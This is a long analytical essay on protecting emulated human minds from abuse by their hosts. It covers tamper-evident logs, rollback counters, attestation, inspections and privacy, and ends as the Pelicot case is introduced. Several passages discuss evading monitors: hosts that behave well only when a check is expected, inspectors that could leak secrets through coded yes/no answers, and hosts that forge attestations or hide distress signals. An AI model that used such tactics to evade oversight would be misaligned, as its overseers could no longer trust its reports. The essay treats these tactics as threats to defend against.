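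*Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) describes how Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com in September 2015 that Google had not requested. Google found it in the public logs and published an account within four days. According to SecurityWeek, Symantec said it had issued this and other certificates only for testing. Symantec's own inquiry counted 23 test certificates, but Google soon found others, according to Slashdot's *Google Threatens Action Against Symantec After Botched Investigation*. An abusive host would probably also call its unexplained runs tests, and a public log would let outsiders check how many there were.

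A more recent case went worse. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates without permission, again as tests, for an address that the internet company uses for a public service. The certificates were in the public logs the whole time. Cloudflare runs a service that alerts other companies to such certificates, yet it noticed nothing until outsiders raised the matter in September 2025. Its alerts did not cover this kind of address, and it had not turned on alerts for all its own names because there were too many ordinary certificates. It also misfiled the first two reports from outsiders.

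A large host might restore thousands of emulations a day for good reasons, and a watcher alerted to each one would soon stop reading the alerts. It would be more useful to send each emulation's representative a short, regular statement of how many hours of experience were lost and why, and to raise an alarm when the total is unusual.

Certificate Transparency also has an advantage that emulations would lack, because major browsers reject certificates that come without proof of logging. Cloudflare calls its discovery of Fina's certificates lucky because most programs that use its service do not require this proof, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. A host that secretly abuses a copy never has to show that copy to anybody. Customers could refuse to deal with an emulated worker that has no current log receipts, and insurers could refuse to cover its host. That would encourage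 hosts to log the worker's ordinary day, but it would not affect a spur that does no work for anybody.

### Two logs for two readers

A host could also keep two versions of the log. An inspector would compare the log with a computing meter, so the inspector's version must include the ten-hour run for the totals to match. The host would rather leave that run out of the version it shows the worker's representative, who would ask why the worker remembers nothing of it. Each version can have a valid chain and a valid tree, so neither reader would find anything wrong.

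Laurie and colleagues admit that a dishonest log could show different roots to different people, and their standard does not include a remedy. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a root should pass it on to several auditors, who compare the roots they receive. Alternatively, the host can publish each root in one place where everyone sees the same thing.

A stricter version would use a fixed group of witnesses. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that the new log contains everything in the one it last signed, and readers accept only roots with enough signatures. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures, any two accepted versions of the log must share at least three signers, so the host would have to corrupt three witnesses to show different logs to different people. It would help if the witnesses had little in common, for example a trade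 union, a university, a foreign regulator, a newspaper and a rival host. They would see only hashes, so they would not gain access to anybody's private life.

### A counter that the host cannot turn back

Reading a log takes time, but an outside counter could expose a rollback automatically. Suppose the emulation's software counts the minutes the worker experiences and stores the count as part of the worker's state. An outside body keeps a second count, adds one each time the software reports a new minute, and never subtracts.

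At 09:00 both counts stand at 50,000. During the abuse the worker experiences 600 minutes, so by 09:06 both stand at 50,600. The host then restores the snapshot, which returns the worker's own count to 50,000 while the outside count stays at 50,600. When the software reports the next minute as number 50,001, the outside body can see at once that 600 minutes are missing. After eighty such runs the difference would be 48,000 minutes.

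The host might edit the restored worker's count to 50,600. To guard against this, the outside body should also keep the hash of the worker's last state, B, and check it when the worker starts again. The edited worker would fail the check because only state B has that hash, and the host has thrown B away.

Computer scientists developed such counters because attackers use rollbacks against ordinary programs. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a service that the messaging app Signal runs to protect users' secret keys with a short PIN. The service limits the number of wrong guesses. An attacker who controls the computer could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and try again until a guess worked. A host could question an emulation in the same way, restoring it after each failed attempt until it revealed a secret.

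Parno, Lorch and colleagues point out in *Memoir* that an accidental crash can look like an attack to a program that checks its saved state against a counter. If the machine fails after the counter has gone up but before it saves the new state, the newest surviving state is out of date, and a program that insists on a match would never start again. They solve this by keeping a short summary of all the program's inputs in protected memory. After a crash, the program may go back to an earlier state, but only to repeat the same inputs, so it ends up where it was.

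This would be a good rule for emulations after ordinary failures. If a disk fails at 11:00 and the newest snapshot is from 10:00, the host feeds the worker the same hour again, and the worker keeps its memories. Somebody then lives through that hour twice. Most people would probably accept that for an hour of paperwork, but repeating an hour of agony would be cruel, so the host should be able to ask an outside body for an exception.

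*Rollbaccine* (2025), like similar work on ordinary software, distinguishes two levels of protection. It uses "detection" for a program that never runs on out-of-date data, even if that means it cannot run at all, and "resistance" for one that can also recover. Refusing to run is safe for a bank's database, but an emulation that had been rolled back would stay switched off because of what the host did. The outside body should therefore let the emulation run, record the mismatch and report it. Recovery would be better, but it needs an up-to-date copy of the mind that the host cannot delete.

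Speed is another constraint. Parno and colleagues note that the specification for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, requires its counters to go up only once every five seconds, and that its permanent memory was expected to last for about 100,000 writes. A worker running at 100 times human speed would experience more than eight minutes in those five seconds. Counters spread over several machines are much faster. In one test of Nimble on widely separated machines, adding a record took about 30 thousandths of a second. Such a worker would experience that as three seconds, so the system is fast enough to count the minutes the worker experiences.

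Spreading the counter across several processors also makes it harder to reset. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker could defeat their system only by resetting all the processors. This helps against a host only if other people own some of the machines. In *HarborMaster*, Mishra, Thomas and colleagues use the fact that a rollback breaks the order of cause and effect between machines. If a colleague's computer has received the worker's twelfth message of the day, but the worker's computer has a record of sending only eleven, somebody has rolled the worker back.

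Most of this research treats every rollback as an attack, but an emulation might want one after an accident. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes Rebound, a system that allows rollbacks with permission. Rebound adds the old state as a new version and records where it came from, so the version count never goes down. When data is deleted, a marker called a tombstone stays in the log. A separate monitor must record each change, because a program that wrote its own log could leave changes out or put them in the wrong order. The extra work added less than a second to simple software updates. In the 09:00 example, the monitor would belong to an outside body, or at least to someone the host could not dismiss.

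### What the host never enters

These methods can only prove things about entries that reach the log, so they cannot show that every run was logged. If the host abused a secret copy on a second computer with no logging software, the original worker's two counts would still agree and every proof would succeed.

Copies are a problem even for programs on secure hardware. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 designs that use a security feature of Intel processors, and found that an attacker could exploit 14 of them by running a second copy. Three of the 14 had counters that protected them against rollback. A counter can show that a program has gone back to an old state, but two copies that start from the newest state both look up to date. Briongos and colleagues have a method that detects copies on the same machine by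 the traces they leave in the processor's shared memory, but it would not reveal a copy on another machine.

A host can also make false entries. It might report normal speed during a run at 100 times that speed, or submit another file's hash as the worker's. Crosby and Wallach accept that people can put garbage into their log, and promise only that nobody can hide or change an entry afterwards. A false entry still helps a prosecutor, because it commits the host to a detailed story that other evidence may contradict.

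Making it an offence to run an emulation off the record gives hosts a reason to log everything, but it does not help anyone find the hosts who break the law. Either somebody has to look for unlogged machines, or the technology has to make it impossible to run an emulation without logging it.

### What attestation adds

Attestation is a technical attempt to do this. When a suitable processor loads a program, it computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with a key inside the chip. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved version. Angel and colleagues explain that this lets a customer confirm that a cloud company is running the customer's software and not a modified copy.

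A regulator could approve emulation software that sends its own log entries and stops if it gets no receipts. An outside body would release the key to an emulation's snapshots only to a machine that proved it was running this software. The host could still copy the snapshot file to another computer, but could not unscramble it without the key. This would do more than any log to prevent usable secret copies, provided that nobody had ever held an unscrambled version. The original brain scan remains a gap, because anyone who kept it could rebuild the same person and run them on any machine.

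Attestation also cannot protect stored data by itself. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman note in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that secure hardware guards a program only while it runs, so someone can replace its saved data with an older version once the power is off. The approved software would therefore still need the outside counter.

The main weakness is that the host has physical access to the machines. Angel and colleagues say that current secure processors from Intel and AMD, and Amazon's equivalent, do not protect against an attacker with such access. Cloud customers accept this because they trust the company to keep intruders away from the machines. A victim of the host cannot rely on that trust, because the host is the attacker. In 2025 university researchers read the memory traffic of such processors with small devices placed between the chip and its memory. The equipment cost about $50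 to $1,000, and in some cases the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations.

A host with a stolen signing key could run any software and still produce a valid attestation that it was running the approved version. Manufacturers can withdraw a key once they know it was stolen, but the host would have every reason to hide the theft. A false attestation would be worse than none, because the defence could show the jury a genuine-looking signature covering the six minutes. The law should therefore treat a valid attestation as evidence that other evidence can outweigh.

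The size of the machine might help protect the records at first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a moderately detailed human emulation would need a computing cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, a data centre that opened with about 100,000 processors. The host would have to attest every processor, and a forger might have to tamper with a large share of them. Few organisations could run an emulation, and neighbours would notice the building. This protection would gradually disappear as computing became cheaper.

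### Fingerprints or whole minds

A log of hashes needs little storage. At 300 bytes per entry and one entry per minute of experience, a year of an emulation's life takes up less than 200 megabytes. But an investigator needs the snapshot, not only its hash, to find out what the worker went through. If the host deletes state B, its hash proves only that the worker was once in a state that nobody can now produce.

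A snapshot might be far larger than the earlier estimate of 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, from the Future of Humanity Institute, gives 8,000 terabytes for a model of neurons that send each other pulses, 10,000 for one that also tracks electrical activity within each cell, and a million for one that also includes the cell's chemistry.

At a rough present price of $20 a terabyte for disk storage, a 2,000-terabyte snapshot would cost $40,000, a 10,000-terabyte snapshot $200,000, and a million-terabyte snapshot $20 million. Keeping a full 2,000-terabyte snapshot every day would cost nearly $15 million a year for each emulation, before electricity or spare copies, which is more than any regulator could demand. Forecasts of falling prices are not much comfort, because the roadmap predicted that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes of working memory by 2019, when the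 real price was probably more than $20 million.

Even hashing a mind is slow. A processor core that hashes a gigabyte a second would need about 23 days for 2,000 terabytes. With a Merkle tree, ten thousand cores could each hash a part and finish in a little over three minutes. The host has to read the whole state anyway when it saves or loads a snapshot, so hashing it then is reasonable, but a full hash for every minute of experience is not.

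The host could keep the content more cheaply by storing one full snapshot and afterwards only the differences, since much of a brain's structure changes little in a day. If 1% of the data changed, each addition would take 20 terabytes and cost $400, though nobody knows the true proportion. The host could also record everything that goes into the emulation, mainly what it sees and hears in its simulated office. At good-quality video rates, this is about 100 gigabytes a day, some 20,000 times less than a snapshot. Anyone with the morning's snapshot and the day's inputs could then replay them to reconstruct any later state. Replay works only if the software does exactly the same thing every time, and Parno and colleagues list clocks, random numbers and processors working in parallel as the usual reasons why programs do not. These are manageable in small programs, but would be a serious engineering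 problem with 100,000 processors.

Random sampling would reduce the cost further. Before discarding a state, the host would send its hash to an outside body, which would then draw a random number and answer "keep" or "delete". The host could not predict the answer, and having already sent the hash, it could not substitute a harmless state afterwards. If the outside body kept one state in a hundred, a host that abused a worker eighty times in a day would have a 55% chance of having at least one incriminating state archived, and a 98% chance over five days at that rate. A host that did it once would probably escape. Sampling also misses runs that the host never declares, so it depends on attestation or inspection to get those runs into the log.

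### Who should hold a copy of a mind

Haber and Stornetta considered a "digital safety-deposit box", in which a trusted service keeps a copy of every document. They rejected it for reasons that apply more strongly to minds. The service could read everything, lose or damage its copy, or conspire with its client. Large files also take a long time to send and a lot of space to store. A 2,000-terabyte snapshot would take almost two days to send over a very fast connection of 100 gigabits a second.

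For documents, a hash solved the first three problems because the client could keep the original. With emulated minds, the client is the host, which has a strong reason to get rid of the original. A snapshot's custodian could also do much worse than read it, because anyone with enough computing power could run it in secret.

No single body should therefore be able to open a snapshot. The approved software could encrypt the state as it saves it and split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. An ordinary storage company can hold the encrypted file, since it could not read the contents. The host could pay for the storage, but at least one copy should be beyond its control. If the host had managed to hand over junk data, the file would not match the hash in the log when a court opened it.

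Choosing the keyholders is harder. Police and prosecutors need access to evidence, but they would also be tempted to question a witness's snapshot repeatedly, restoring it after each refusal, so they should never hold three parts of the key between them. A court could hold one part and an independent registry another. The emulation should choose at least two keyholders, perhaps a relative and a lawyer, before anything has gone wrong. A worker whose host controls its messages might not choose freely, so the registry should confirm the choice in one of its calls.

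Three keyholders could still agree to misuse a snapshot, or thieves could steal three parts of the key. The safest rule would forbid running a snapshot without a court order and require any machine that runs one to keep the same log a host must keep.

The longer the registry keeps a snapshot, the more likely it is that somebody will misuse it. But State B is all that remains of the branch that lived through the ten hours. On some views of identity that branch was a separate person, and deleting State B would end any chance of restarting and comforting them. A sealed snapshot feels nothing, so the decision can wait, and the registry should keep the snapshot at least until the time limit for prosecution has passed. After that, the restored worker seems the best person to ask, though the worker never knew the person in the file and might reasonably not want to decide.

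## Inspecting the hosts

A tamper-evident log cannot reveal a secret copy on an unlogged machine, so someone must be able to inspect computers, including privately owned ones. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, arguing that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of housing a digital mind because so much that matters will happen inside computers. They add that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse.

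Child protection is a good comparison up to a point. A child depends on the adults at home much as an emulation depends on its host, and the state mostly leaves families alone until somebody reports a suspicion. In an emergency, a court in England can order the child's removal for up to eight days. A court might similarly order a host to pause an emulation, which the emulation would not experience, and move it to a machine run by an independent body.

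Child protection relies on teachers who notice bruises, neighbours who hear shouting and children who eventually tell someone. *Vulnerable digital minds* (Ziesche, 2025) recommends similar safeguards for digital minds, such as software that looks for unexplained errors or changes in how a mind communicates, and a channel for reporting abuse. A mind rolled back to its state before the abuse would show none of these signs and have nothing to report. Inspectors would therefore have to check hosts routinely, without waiting for a suspicion, which few people would accept in their own homes.

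At first the checks would not reach homes, because only a large computing centre could run a human emulation. But if an emulation initially needed about 100,000 processors and that number halved every two and a half years, a single processor would be enough after about 40 years. A legislature could therefore begin by licensing the large centres and would have several decades to decide what to do about smaller hosts.

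### An inspector that forgets

To find out whether a host is abusing an emulation, an inspector may have to see the emulation's thoughts and private messages, and the host's trade secrets. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving this job to a digital mind. It would have full access to the computer, report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so that anyone could check how it worked.

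Hanson has a similar idea in *Rules*, part of his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An isolated police spur could examine any private data in detail and, if it found nothing illegal, end quietly. Outsiders would learn only that it had found nothing illegal.

Bostrom and Shulman's inspector forgets what it saw even if it finds abuse, while Hanson mentions a quiet end only for a spur that finds nothing. Hanson's version is much more useful to a prosecutor, because a court could do little with a bare "yes" from a witness that can't remember the reason for it. An inspector that finds abuse should keep its memory, pause the worker at once and send a sealed snapshot to the keyholders.

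A "no" is harder to trust, because an inspector that missed the abuse or had been corrupted would give the same answer as an honest one that found none, and then forget the visit. However, a digital inspector is easier to test than a human one. The supervising body could mix staged scenes into the real visits and count the inspector's mistakes. The scenes must not contain real victims, but Bostrom and Shulman think a well-off digital actor may play a character in pain, as human actors do, if the performance doesn't create an inner character who really suffers. The body could also keep a random sample of the states that inspectors had passed and have a differently built inspector recheck them.

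Public source code would not be enough to show that an inspector was honest. If the inspector were itself an emulation, its loyalties would be in the brain data rather than in the program that runs it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss the same difficulty for "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements between rivals. The rivals could build one together, but this fails if one can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less expert party could design the bot and the more expert party could examine it. Hosts will usually understand the technology better than emulations' representatives do, so the representatives would commission the inspector and the hosts would check it. This works only if the representatives can get a capable enough inspector built.

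Shulman proposes joint inspection teams for treaties between states. Each party contributes copies of a mind it trusts, an open-source program protects the team from tampering, and each member has its own way of alerting the outside world. A team inspecting a host might have one member chosen by the regulator, one by a union of emulations and one by the host's industry. The host would then have to corrupt all three to hide a crime.

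The host needs to know that the inspector really forgets. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that people cannot prove they have forgotten something, and that software could keep a hidden copy unless technology prevents it. It suggests attested hardware, but a host could tamper with that, so the regulator should supply the inspector's machine and seal it before it enters the building. The machine should have only one narrow channel to the outside. Shulman wants inspectors' messages to be short and public so that they cannot contain codes. Even yes-or-no answers could leak something, since 256 of them are enough to transmit an encryption key of a common length. An inspector that tried this would have to raise well over a hundred false alarms, which somebody would notice.

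Finally, an emulated inspector would also have memories erased. If forgotten suffering counts, then watching torture and forgetting it is bad for the inspector too. The exception proposed earlier for advance consent to erasure covers only kinds of runs that the emulation has experienced and remembers, so inspectors would have to remember at least some visits. A program that feels nothing would be better wherever it could do the job.

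### Scenes that might not be abuse

An inspector that finds a worker screaming in a simulated room might be looking at torture, a horror game, a rescue drill, a rehearsal, or a patient in therapy who has chosen to relive something terrible. Hanson expects that even shallow mind reading would give the law better ways to establish pain and intent and to detect lies. An inspector with full access might be able to check whether the worker agreed to the scene and believes it can leave. But consent engineered by the host would pass that check, and a worker who agreed to a drill may not have agreed to what the drill became.

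Even a low rate of false alarms would matter because abuse is probably rare. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is abusive and that the inspector wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of innocent sessions. In a million sessions, it would find at most 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. About 99% of alarms would therefore be false, and each would lead to a second inspection of somebody's private life.

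The inspector should therefore be able to answer "cannot tell" as well as "yes" and "no". After a "cannot tell", the machine would save a sealed snapshot, and an official would speak to the worker before deciding whether to ask a court to open the snapshot. Most of these cases would probably turn out to involve only a game.

### Watching for suffering instead of reading thoughts

The proposal Access, Monitor, Prevent suggests how to detect suffering in digital minds without relying on what they say. "Access" means knowing roughly what a digital mind's experiences are like. The proposal would allow people to create an advanced digital mind only if it were possible in principle to turn a normally functioning human into that mind by gradual steps, though nobody would have to carry them out. Each step could replace at most a tenth of the system and would have to leave its workings unchanged.

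This test is based on a variation of Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing a brain bit by bit. Suppose that a person sees an apple as red and that their silicon version would see it as green. Somewhere in the replacement there must be two neighbouring versions that see different colours. If engineers switched the person back and forth between them, the apple would seem to flip between red and green. But the brain would work in the same way throughout, so the person would keep saying that nothing had changed. It is hard to believe that a normal, rational mind could miss this. If the argument is right, the silicon version's experiences are probably much like the human's, though perhaps not identical.

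"Monitor" means tracking which states the mind is in, and "prevent" means keeping it out of states associated with suffering in humans. The mind's reports, behaviour and patterns of neural activity would help to identify those states.

An inspectorate could use the monitoring without the prevention. Software on the host's machine could count the minutes each emulation spends in severe distress and report only the total. In the 09:00 example, the total would be close to 600. Nobody would have to read the worker's thoughts. An inspector would visit only if the host could not explain the total.

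The proposal works best for emulations, because most other kinds of digital mind would fail the test of gradual replacement. Even for emulations it has several weaknesses. Researchers do not have a complete list of the brain states that go with suffering. They would also have to show by theory alone that an emulation passes the test, because building the half-silicon versions would create minds that the proposal forbids until they have passed. The test also covers only minds that correspond to a normal human, so an emulation whose host had removed its pain centre would no longer qualify, although it might well suffer less.

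A dishonest host could exploit this by editing the worker to remove the usual signs of distress but not the distress. Bradley and Saad observe that a company has a reason to prevent the appearance of suffering but no similar reason to prevent the suffering itself. They also warn that a mind in training may spend long periods in states unlike those of any normal human, and that we might not be able to interpret these states using neuroscience. The law should therefore forbid edits that interfere with the signs of distress and treat any unexplained edit as grounds for an inspection.

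### Prison visits and slaughterhouse cameras

Independent inspectors already visit places where people cannot leave and may be afraid to complain. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture*, which the General Assembly adopted in 2002, set up an international subcommittee to visit places of detention and requires each member state to create a national body that does the same. According to the Atlas of Torture, a national body must have access to every place of detention, including those that private companies run. It chooses which places to visit and whom to interview, and can interview detainees in private. It is also entitled to know the number and location of these places. A state learns in advance that the subcommittee is coming, but not necessarily which cells it will ask to see.

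The Protocol would not cover the 09:00 worker, because no authority ordered the worker's confinement. It defines detention as confinement in a public or private setting that a person may not leave "by order of any judicial, administrative or other authority". The definition also refers to the detainee as a person. A treaty on emulations could copy most of the powers, but it would need a different definition, perhaps covering any mind that cannot leave a computer without its host's help.

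The subcommittee visits few of its member states each year. It made eight official visits in 2023, when 93 states had joined, according to Capital Ethiopia (2024). By late 2025 there were 96 member states, and BSS's *SPT Welcomes Bangladesh's Ratification of OPCAT* (2025) reported that the subcommittee planned six missions for 2026. At that rate, each state would be visited about once every 16 years. UN Geneva (2026) records that the subcommittee's chair could not attend a meeting in April because the UN lacked cash. The subcommittee also lacks candidates. Thirteen of its 25 seats are up for election in October 2026, but GQUAL Campaign's *What's at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections* (2026) counted only six nominations after the July list came out. The national bodies do most of the work, and the chair told UNB that they keep visiting when the subcommittee cannot.

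Some evidence suggests that visits help. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) compared 16 countries over three decades. Independent monitoring was associated with less torture, but prosecuting torturers had a larger effect, and safeguards in the first hours of detention, such as access to a lawyer and a doctor, had the largest of the three. Bodies that only received complaints had no measurable effect. Comparisons between countries cannot fully separate causes, since a government that welcomes visitors may already be turning against torture. Still, the result on complaints is a reason not to rely mainly on a complaint line to protect emulations.

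Slaughterhouses are a closer match in one respect, because the victims cannot complain at all. Since 2018, England has required every slaughterhouse to have cameras wherever there are live animals. The operator must keep the footage for 90 days and show it to official vets and other inspectors on request. Scotland and Wales now have similar rules, and Spain adopted its own in 2022. These laws require almost complete coverage, but the operator owns the cameras and officials watch only part of the footage.

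Good evidence of what the cameras have achieved is hard to find. Officials count the breaches they discover, and cameras help them discover more, so a higher count could mean either more cruelty or better detection. The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls for improving prison conditions* mentions that Europe's anti-torture committee recommends body-worn cameras to prevent abuse. The best experiments come from the police. When police in Washington, DC randomly assigned cameras to some of more than 2,000 officers, researchers detected no difference in the use of force or in complaints. Cameras may not change behaviour much if people doubt that anyone will watch the footage.

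A host inspectorate would need both footage and visits. Footage lets an inspector choose a moment that has already passed, so the operator has no chance to tidy up first, but a camera shows only the room where it is installed, and a visiting inspector can check other rooms. For emulations, the equivalent of footage is a stored record of everything the emulation saw and heard, and a visiting inspector could find a rack of processors missing from the host's list.

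Prison visitors rely heavily on private interviews, which would be useless after the rollback. But the 09:06 state remembers all ten hours. The law could require the host, before restoring the snapshot, to let an outside body speak privately to the branch that is about to end, on the outside body's own machine. The branch could describe how the host had treated it and object to being ended. If an ordinary worker went through 500 rollbacks a year, one-minute interviews would take a little over eight hours a year. Some victims would still be too frightened to talk, as some prisoners are, because the host would go on controlling the restored worker.

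### How many checks are enough

An emulated inspector needs about as much computing as the emulation it watches, so constant inspection would roughly double the cost of running a mind. Random checks are far cheaper. Suppose that a session is one hour of an emulation's experience and that 1% of a host's sessions are abusive. Each random check then has a 99% chance of landing on an innocent session. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one abusive session is:

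1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of checks an inspector needs depends on how common the abuse is and hardly at all on the size of the host. As a rough rule, 95% confidence takes three divided by the rate of abuse, which is 300 checks for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. An inspector that finds nothing in 300 checks has good evidence that fewer than 1% of sessions are abusive, but at a host with 30 million sessions, that could still leave nearly 300,000 abusive ones.

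Checks are likely to miss rare abuse. If the 09:00 worker ran at normal speed all year apart from one ten-hour run of abuse, about one session in 877 would be abusive, and 300 checks would have a 29% chance of finding that abuse. A 95% chance would take more than 2,000 checks a year for that worker. This is a strong reason to concentrate on rollbacks and deletions, where one conversation can reveal a whole run.

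The inspectorate should also schedule checks by how much experience a mind has had, rather than by clock time. The abuse lasted six minutes by an ordinary clock, so a check at a random time that day would have had a 0.4% chance of catching it. But the worker lived through 33.9 hours that day, ten of them abusive, so a check at a random point in the worker's experience would have had a 29% chance. The approved software could stop the emulation at a secret, randomly chosen minute of its experience and wait for the inspector. The emulation would not notice the wait.

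The arithmetic fails if the host decides what the inspector sees. A host that picks the sessions itself will pick ones without abuse, and the inspector will find nothing however many are checked. Partial control is nearly as bad. If 1% of sessions are abusive and the host can keep nine-tenths of those off the list, the rate on the list falls to about 0.1%, and 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding one. An inspector who found none would wrongly report that abuse was probably below 1%.

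A host could also behave well only when it expected a check. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions until the test was over. To prevent this, the outside body should choose the sessions to check at random, and only after the host has committed its log. It should also compare the log with the independent meter, because checking the logged sessions would not show what happened in any that the host left out.

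### Privacy of thought and the power of the state

Human rights law protects private thought more strictly than almost anything else, and an inspector with full access could read all of it. Defenders of the forgetful inspector can answer that it reveals what it reads only if it finds a crime. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about police dogs in 1983 and 2005, when it held that letting a dog sniff luggage or a car for drugs is not a search, because the sniff reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to hide.

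The argument has limits even for dogs. Justice Souter objected in 2005 that real dogs make mistakes, and in 2013 the Court decided that taking a dog to the front door of a house was a search. A mind deserves at least as much privacy as a porch. Making the inspector forget what it read prevents gossip, blackmail and the theft of trade secrets, but it does not undo the intrusion, just as a host cannot undo abuse by erasing the victim's memory. Bostrom and Shulman themselves think it conceivable that an AI able to model a person's inner thoughts could violate privacy "merely by thinking".

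Inspectors should rarely need to read the emulated minds, because the distress count and the interviews before rollbacks would deal with most cases. Neither requires looking inside a mind beyond a few signs of pain. Inspectors could get full access only when an alarm is unexplained and a court permits it.

The more serious fear is about who controls the inspectors. Just Tech's *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination*, an extract from a book by the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, argues that even law-abiding people should not want to live one warrant away from total digital exposure. Ferguson is writing about smart devices and public cameras, but a government that could inspect emulations would also have access to thoughts. Shulman notes that a state could staff its police with copies of one loyal mind, perhaps one for every other resident, and restart each copy regularly to keep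 its loyalty from drifting. The state could use these police to enforce a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

Inspectors could also have more to check. Bostrom and Shulman expect that laws on wages, gambling, prostitution and drugs might have to apply inside computers once most people live there. Adding a question to an inspector's list would take only a software update.

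The best safeguard is to divide control. A statute could fix the inspectors' questions, and changes to their software could require signatures from several bodies, including one that emulations elect. Bostrom and Shulman recommend joint control of this kind for AI security forces. The inspectors must also be able to visit the state's own machines, since police forces, armies and prisons may be hosts too. These safeguards would not stop a government determined to rewrite the statute and dismiss the people who sign. But such a government could read the minds on its territory without an inspectorate, which would mainly save it some time. Anyone who still finds the danger too great could consistently argue for forbidding human emulations, but allowing them without any inspection would leave the worker unprotected.

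### Surveillance without real consent

Bradley and Saad list constant surveillance among the ten wrongs that OpenMind does to Emma. The company watches her behaviour and thoughts, usually without her knowledge, to learn how she acts when she believes she is alone. Bradley and Saad compare her to a citizen of a futuristic totalitarian regime. They do not think the monitoring would become acceptable if the company shaped her to agree to it, because her agreement would rest on earlier deception and brainwashing. She also could not have consented in advance to the process that produced her agreement.

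An inspectorate could avoid part of this objection because it would watch the host on Emma's behalf, whereas OpenMind watches Emma in secret for its own purposes. The inspectorate could tell every emulation that checks take place, what they look for and, afterwards, when one happened. It would keep the timing secret beforehand so that the host could not prepare.

Some emulations would still sincerely object to inspections. But if an objection could stop an inspection, an abusive host would make sure its workers objected, by choosing compliant people to copy or by editing the rest. Emulations hosted by someone else should therefore not be able to opt out. An emulation that controls its own hardware has a better claim to be left alone, but it could still mistreat its own copies. The inspectorate might therefore ask it how many copies it had run and for how long, and nothing more.

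### Hidden and encrypted computing

Cryptography might let a host run a mind that no inspector can see. Garfinkel (2017) describes fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer perform any calculation on data that stays encrypted throughout, so the computer's owner sees neither the data nor the result. Garfinkel also considers the prediction that more of the channels used for surveillance may "go dark". Bostrom and Shulman cite his later survey, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, when they concede that some things may become easier to hide. A company that rented out processors running this kind of encryption could not tell whether a customer was forecasting the weather or running a human mind, so it would have nothing to report.

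For now the technique is far too slow for this, typically making a calculation thousands of times slower. Even at a thousandfold slowdown, ten hours of experience that would otherwise take ten hours to compute would take more than a year, and the electricity would cost a thousand times as much. An abuser who used the technique would also be easier to spot from outside. The secure processors that support attestation are a bigger problem, because they hide a customer's program from the computer's owner with little loss of speed.

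Encryption hides what a computer is doing, but not how hard it is working. The law could therefore require anyone who rents enough secure processors to run a mind to prove that their software is on an approved list, or to let an inspection program run inside the same protected area. Banks and hospitals would find this a nuisance, and some would have good reasons to dislike an official program next to their data, but they are also the customers most used to audits. The rule would not cover people who own their machines, so inspectors there would have to rely on electricity readings and the right to visit the premises.

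### Hosts that move abroad

A host that disliked inspection could move to a country without it. It could ship its emulated workforce on disks, which would be faster than moving people. Shulman explains that some countries might welcome such hosts because emulations could make an economy grow so fast that a country with strict rules would fall behind its rivals within months. Governments might drop their rules to keep up.

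Countries can also leave inspection schemes, as Russia did when it withdrew from the European system of prison visits. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that no external, independent body now monitors detention there, and regrets that most of the reports on past visits remain confidential. Russia could prevent their publication because the system lets each state decide. Twenty countries have now agreed to automatic publication, most recently the United Kingdom and Latvia in early 2026. An agreement on emulations should make publication automatic from the start, so that the reports on a country would stay public even if it left.

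Inspectors cannot enter a country that refuses them, but other countries can reduce the advantage hosts gain by moving there. Britain and the United States already prosecute their own citizens for sexually abusing children abroad, and they could do the same to citizens who abuse emulations abroad. They could make it a crime to send a snapshot to a country without inspectors. They could also refuse to buy work from uninspected hosts, much as the European Union requires foreign slaughterhouses that export meat to it to certify that they meet equivalent animal welfare standards. A host that wanted foreign customers would then need inspectors wherever it was. This would do little to deter a host that abused copies for pleasure and sold nothing.

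Shulman's joint teams are the most ambitious proposal. Rival countries would admit each other's inspectors, who would be regularly restored from a saved state so that they could not carry home military or commercial secrets. A government would still have to care enough about emulations, or about its trade, to let the inspectors in.

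## Proving the case without the victim's memory

An inspector's alarm or an employee's report could start an investigation, but a prosecutor would have to prove the abuse in court, and the restored worker would truthfully say that it remembers no abuse. Courts have convicted people whose victims remembered little or nothing, though usually because the offenders had kept incriminating evidence.

### The Pelicot case

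From 2011 to 2020 a Frenchman, Dominique Pelicot, drugged his wife Gisèle, raped her and invited men he had met online to rape her too. She knew nothing about it, and none of the men went to the police. Her memory lapses were so bad that she feared she had Alzheimer's disease, but none of the doctors she consulted suspected drugs.

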